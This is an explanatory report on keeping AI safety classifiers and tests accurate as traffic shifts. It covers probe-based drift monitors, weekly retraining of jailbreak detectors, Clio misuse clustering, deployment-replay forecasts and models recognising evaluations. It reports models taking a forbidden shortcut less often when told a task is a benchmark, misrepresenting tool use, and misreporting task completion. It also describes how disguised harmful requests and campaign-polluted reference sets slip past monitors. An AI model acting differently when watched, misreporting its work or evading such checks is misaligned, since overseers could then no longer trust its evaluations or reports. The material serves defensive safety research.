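People who want harmful answers have a reason to disguise their requests. A fraudster whose request for a fake invoice is blocked may call it a "late supplier payment" and try again, whereas an accountant whose request for a formula fails will ask more clearly. Because harmful requests can change in this way, a description of last month's attempts may soon be out of date.

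The share of prompts that a safety classifier blocks can stay constant while harmful prompts get through. Suppose the office's classifier wrongly blocks 20 ordinary prompts a month and lets all five fake-invoice prompts through. It then blocks 2% of prompts in both March and October, and someone who watches only that figure will see no change. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) points out this weakness and proposes monitoring the classifier's likely mistakes instead.

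### Estimating a safety classifier's mistakes

In their method, the operator first writes a safety policy. People or a language model then apply the policy to a sample of prompts and answers, and any verdict of the classifier that disagrees with theirs counts as wrong. These examples train two probes, small models that use the classifier's internal activations to predict whether its verdict is wrong. The system then works as follows:

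1. The classifier marks a prompt and its answer as safe or unsafe. One probe checks the safe verdicts, which can be wrong only by missing harm. The other checks the unsafe verdicts, which can be wrong only by blocking something harmless.
2. The probe estimates the probability that the verdict is wrong. If it is above 50%, the system reverses the verdict.
3. A monitor counts doubtful verdicts of each kind and compares them with the usual rate. It keeps running totals, much like a CUSUM chart, and needs no new labels.
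4. After an alarm, the operator labels 300 recent items (the audit) and retrains the probes with them.
5. The operator tests the new probes on another 300 labelled items. The system passes if the share of harm it catches and the share of harmless items it blocks are each at most five percentage points worse than before the shift.
6. If it fails, the operator labels more items, up to 1,200 in all besides the test items. If it still fails, the operator fine-tunes the classifier itself.

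Averaging the probabilities from step 2 gives an estimated error rate. Suppose the probe for safe verdicts gives each fake-invoice prompt an 80% chance of being a mistake and each of the other 975 passed prompts a 0.2% chance. The estimate would then be about six missed harmful prompts in October, compared with two in March. It is reliable only while the probabilities match current traffic, and a new kind of attack can make them inaccurate. If the probe gave the fake invoices 0.2% as well, the estimate would stay at two.

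Sandoval and Topcu compared separate probes with a single shared probe in 60 paired runs, and the separate probes agreed with the policy more often in every pair. Across three classifiers and two datasets, reversing doubtful verdicts caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had passed. In the case where it caught 81%, the share of harmless items blocked also rose, from 1.8% to 8.8%.

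### Ten simulated campaigns

To test the alarm, the researchers used Llama Guard 3 and ten categories of harm that they had kept out of the probes' training data. In each run, one category's share of traffic rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, ten for each category, but by then the category's median share of traffic was 11.5%. At that share, about 420 items from the category had already arrived, some of them harmless. The category detected soonest had a median share of 6.3%, far above the 0.5% of harmful prompts in the office.

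The monitor also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 streams without a campaign. A plain KS test on the classifier's scores, similar to Leong's monitor, raised none and detected all 100 campaigns, at a median share of 13.4%. However, it let through about 150 more campaign items than the monitor did before raising the alarm. An operator who wants only an alarm might reasonably choose the KS test, but it has no probes to retrain afterwards.

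In a separate set of 100 episodes, retraining the probes was enough in 79, without changing the classifier. This took a median of 600 labels, including those for the final test. The new probes caught more harm than the old ones in only 44 of the 79 episodes, the same amount in 27 and less in eight, with a median gain of 1.4 percentage points. The final test is imprecise. In one episode, its 300 items included only 47 unsafe ones, so missing two or three of them was enough to use up the five-point tolerance.

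Sandoval and Topcu used fine-tuning, their last resort, only once. They did so after a failure on the 300-item test, but the original classifier with retrained probes met the standard on a larger set of 2,820 items. The experiment therefore does not show that fine-tuning was necessary.

Repeated attacks exposed a more serious weakness. After each repair, the system added the latest campaign to its reference traffic, as a rolling reference does. In one run, 54% of the reference set was campaign material after four campaigns, and a fifth campaign, this one fraud, raised no alarm. Without an alarm there was no audit, so nobody would have learned how much harm got through.

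The only explanation that comes with an alarm is the direction of the errors. All ten campaigns triggered the alarm through the safe verdicts, which indicates missed harm. Two further campaigns, built from harmless items that the classifier tended to block, triggered it through the unsafe verdicts. Reviewers therefore know whether to start with passed or blocked items, but they still have to read those items to learn that the problem is fake invoices. Natural-language diffing could describe the passed items that the probe scores as most doubtful, but the study did not try it. Sparse autoencoder features could do the same only if their builder had not removed the harmful ones.

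The office could use the method only with a classifier it runs itself, because the probes need the classifier's internal activations. Probes that received only the classifier's score caught 10 to 48 percentage points less of the missed harm. The campaigns were also all artificial, and Sandoval and Topcu note that nobody has tested the method on drift in live traffic.

### Retraining a jailbreak detector every week

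An alarm may be unnecessary if the classifier is easy to retrain. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) combined 3,900 jailbreaks with 19,650 harmless prompts from WildChat, all dated between February and December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

In one experiment, a jailbreak detector was retrained every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels. This reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3% at a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts. Retraining on correct labels did no better. The retraining followed a fixed schedule, so the improvement required neither a drift alarm nor a description of what had changed.

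Training the detector on its own labels works because most jailbreaks in the collection changed slowly, so the detector could still recognise each week's new variants. If a completely new technique appeared, the detector would label it harmless and then train on that mistake. The collection may also make the task look easier than it is. Most of its jailbreaks were sampled daily from 76 templates on a public website, according to users' votes, and the researchers assumed that attackers did not adapt to the detector.

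Piet and colleagues built a second check for new jailbreak techniques. When an answer looks harmful, a language model separates the reusable part of the prompt from the harmful request. The system then combines the reusable part with ten other harmful requests and counts how many kinds of harm the answers contain. At a similar rate of false alarms, this check missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector, but it caught some computer-generated attacks that the detector missed.

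The researchers suggest using it to alert analysts to possible new threats. Analysts would receive the attack template itself, which is more specific than a direction of error. Neither method would likely help with the fake invoices if the employee simply asked for the email, because there would be no jailbreak to find.

### Misuse and classifier mistakes found with Clio

The closest evidence that written descriptions change safety decisions comes from Anthropic. Its staff look for misuse with Clio, a system that groups conversations and names the groups. For this work they turn off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised employees can trace results back to accounts.

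Tamkin and colleagues describe three cases in which a cluster led to an investigation and Anthropic then removed the accounts:

- Many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they were part of a coordinated spam operation.
- Many accounts used an identical, complicated prompt to start sexually explicit role-play.
- Several accounts with heavy traffic were reselling access to Claude.

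In the keyword case, a safety classifier that evaluates one conversation at a time would not have flagged any of the conversations. Some of the accounts in these cases varied their text enough to evade a simple search for repeated strings, but Clio still grouped their conversations. Staff read the flagged conversations before acting, and Anthropic does not remove accounts based on a cluster alone.

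Anthropic also used Clio when it expected its traffic to change. In October 2024, it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and staff clustered conversations that used the new ability. They adjusted their safety measures and acted against some accounts. Before the 2024 US elections, Claude selected conversations about American politics, and Clio clustered only those. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules forbid.

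Selecting a subject first could also help the office. If 40 of its October prompts concerned payments, the five fake-invoice prompts would make up 12.5% of that group instead of 0.5% of all traffic, so they would be more likely to influence a cluster's title. However, Tamkin and colleagues caution that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

Clio also revealed mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. Claude rated how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5, and staff compared the average rating in each cluster with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two had a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the cluster titles described the kind of mistake:

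| Kind of conversation | Mistake |
|---|---|
| Advice on CVs and job applications | Often flagged, though harmless |
| Programming questions related to security | Often flagged, though harmless |
| Combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons | Often flagged, though harmless |
| Translations of sexually explicit text | Often missed |
| Role-play on sensitive themes without limits | Only 31% flagged |

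A team that knows its classifier mistakes game statistics for threats can collect exactly those examples. If an alarm showed only that over-blocking had increased, the team would still have to find the cause. However, Tamkin and colleagues do not report whether Anthropic retrained the classifiers or how much their accuracy improved. The comparison also treats Claude's ratings as correct.

The evidence for the removed accounts is stronger because the cluster led to their removal, but it lacks a comparison with investigations that didn't use cluster descriptions. For example, investigators with the same time and a list of unusually active accounts might have found the resellers without any descriptions. Apart from the product launch and the election, the clusters also showed misuse at one point in time rather than a change in traffic.

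### Safety tests built from live conversations

Laboratories have also changed their safety tests to resemble what users send. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5 system card (2025), which describes the model's safety tests, that recent models scored almost perfectly on its standard set of harmful requests. The set no longer showed small improvements or declines, so the company added a harder one with conversations representative of live traffic.

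The later GPT-Live card (2026) uses both synthetic tests and tests drawn from live traffic. OpenAI notes that the synthetic tests cover rare attacks that may hardly appear in live traffic, while the live-traffic tests contain longer conversations, ambiguous requests and users who keep pushing for an unsafe answer. A good score on the synthetic tests may not carry over to real use.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI forecasts how often a new model will misbehave. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, delete the old model's last answer from each and have the new model write another. A language model grades the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. The share of bad answers is the forecast, which the researchers check against live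 answers after release.

When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. They were right 92% of the time for misbehaviour involving forbidden content, such as sexual material, compared with 54% for prompts selected because they had caused trouble before. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. One behaviour, in which the model used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, was 21 times as common as forecast.

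The study also measured how much a shift in prompts matters for safety by having GPT-5.4 answer prompts from the months when GPT-5.2 was in use and prompts from the months when GPT-5.4 was. If the shift had been the only source of error, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Most of the larger errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service. The result covers shifts between similar models, and a major new feature could change the prompts much more.

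Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that older prompts gave worse forecasts. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat conversations and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. The forecasts were worst for six kinds of failure related to tool use, such as misreporting whether a task is complete, with errors about 37 times as large as those for other failures. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024 and contains little tool use.

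A test that replays recent traffic automatically includes any shift in that traffic, so nobody has to describe the shift. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the results of such tests have already informed safety measures and release decisions, but the company gives no example of a decision that would have been different without them.

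The method cannot replace tests written for rare dangers. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

### Models that recognise tests

Another drawback of written tests is that models can often recognise them. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the conversations in every group of traditional tests, compared with 5.4% of live conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Its reasoning suggested it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

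The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found a similar problem in a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Such evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for instance when it has an opportunity to deceive them.

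A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic examined a model's internal activations and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit conversations, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers cannot tell how far to adjust the safety results.

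One small experiment measured such an effect in a related model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The result comes from a single task, and peralice calls it tentative. If it holds more widely, a test that the model recognises could understate misconduct almost fivefold.

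Safety tests are of limited use as a reference set because GPT-5.2 can usually tell traditional tests from live conversations. It would sort about 97% of an even mix of the two correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. A drift detector that compared the two sets would probably raise an alarm every day, whether or not users had changed. Earlier live traffic is a better reference for detecting a shift.

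Reweighting the test results to match live traffic would not solve the problem either, because it fails if almost no test prompt resembles a live one. Matching the mix of topics is not enough, since a test set can contain the right share of emails about invoices and still be worded like an exam.

The office's March prompts came from real staff, so they should not have this problem, but they contain no fraudulent requests. Replaying the October prompts would test the assistant on five. Even if it refused all five, its true failure rate on fraudulent requests could be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence).

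A description of the attempts lets the office write more of them. If the assistant refused all 60 new variations, the upper limit would fall to about 5%, provided it responded as it would to real requests. The office can partly check this by mixing the new prompts with real ones and asking the model which are tests. If the model identifies the new prompts, the office should rewrite them before relying on the score.
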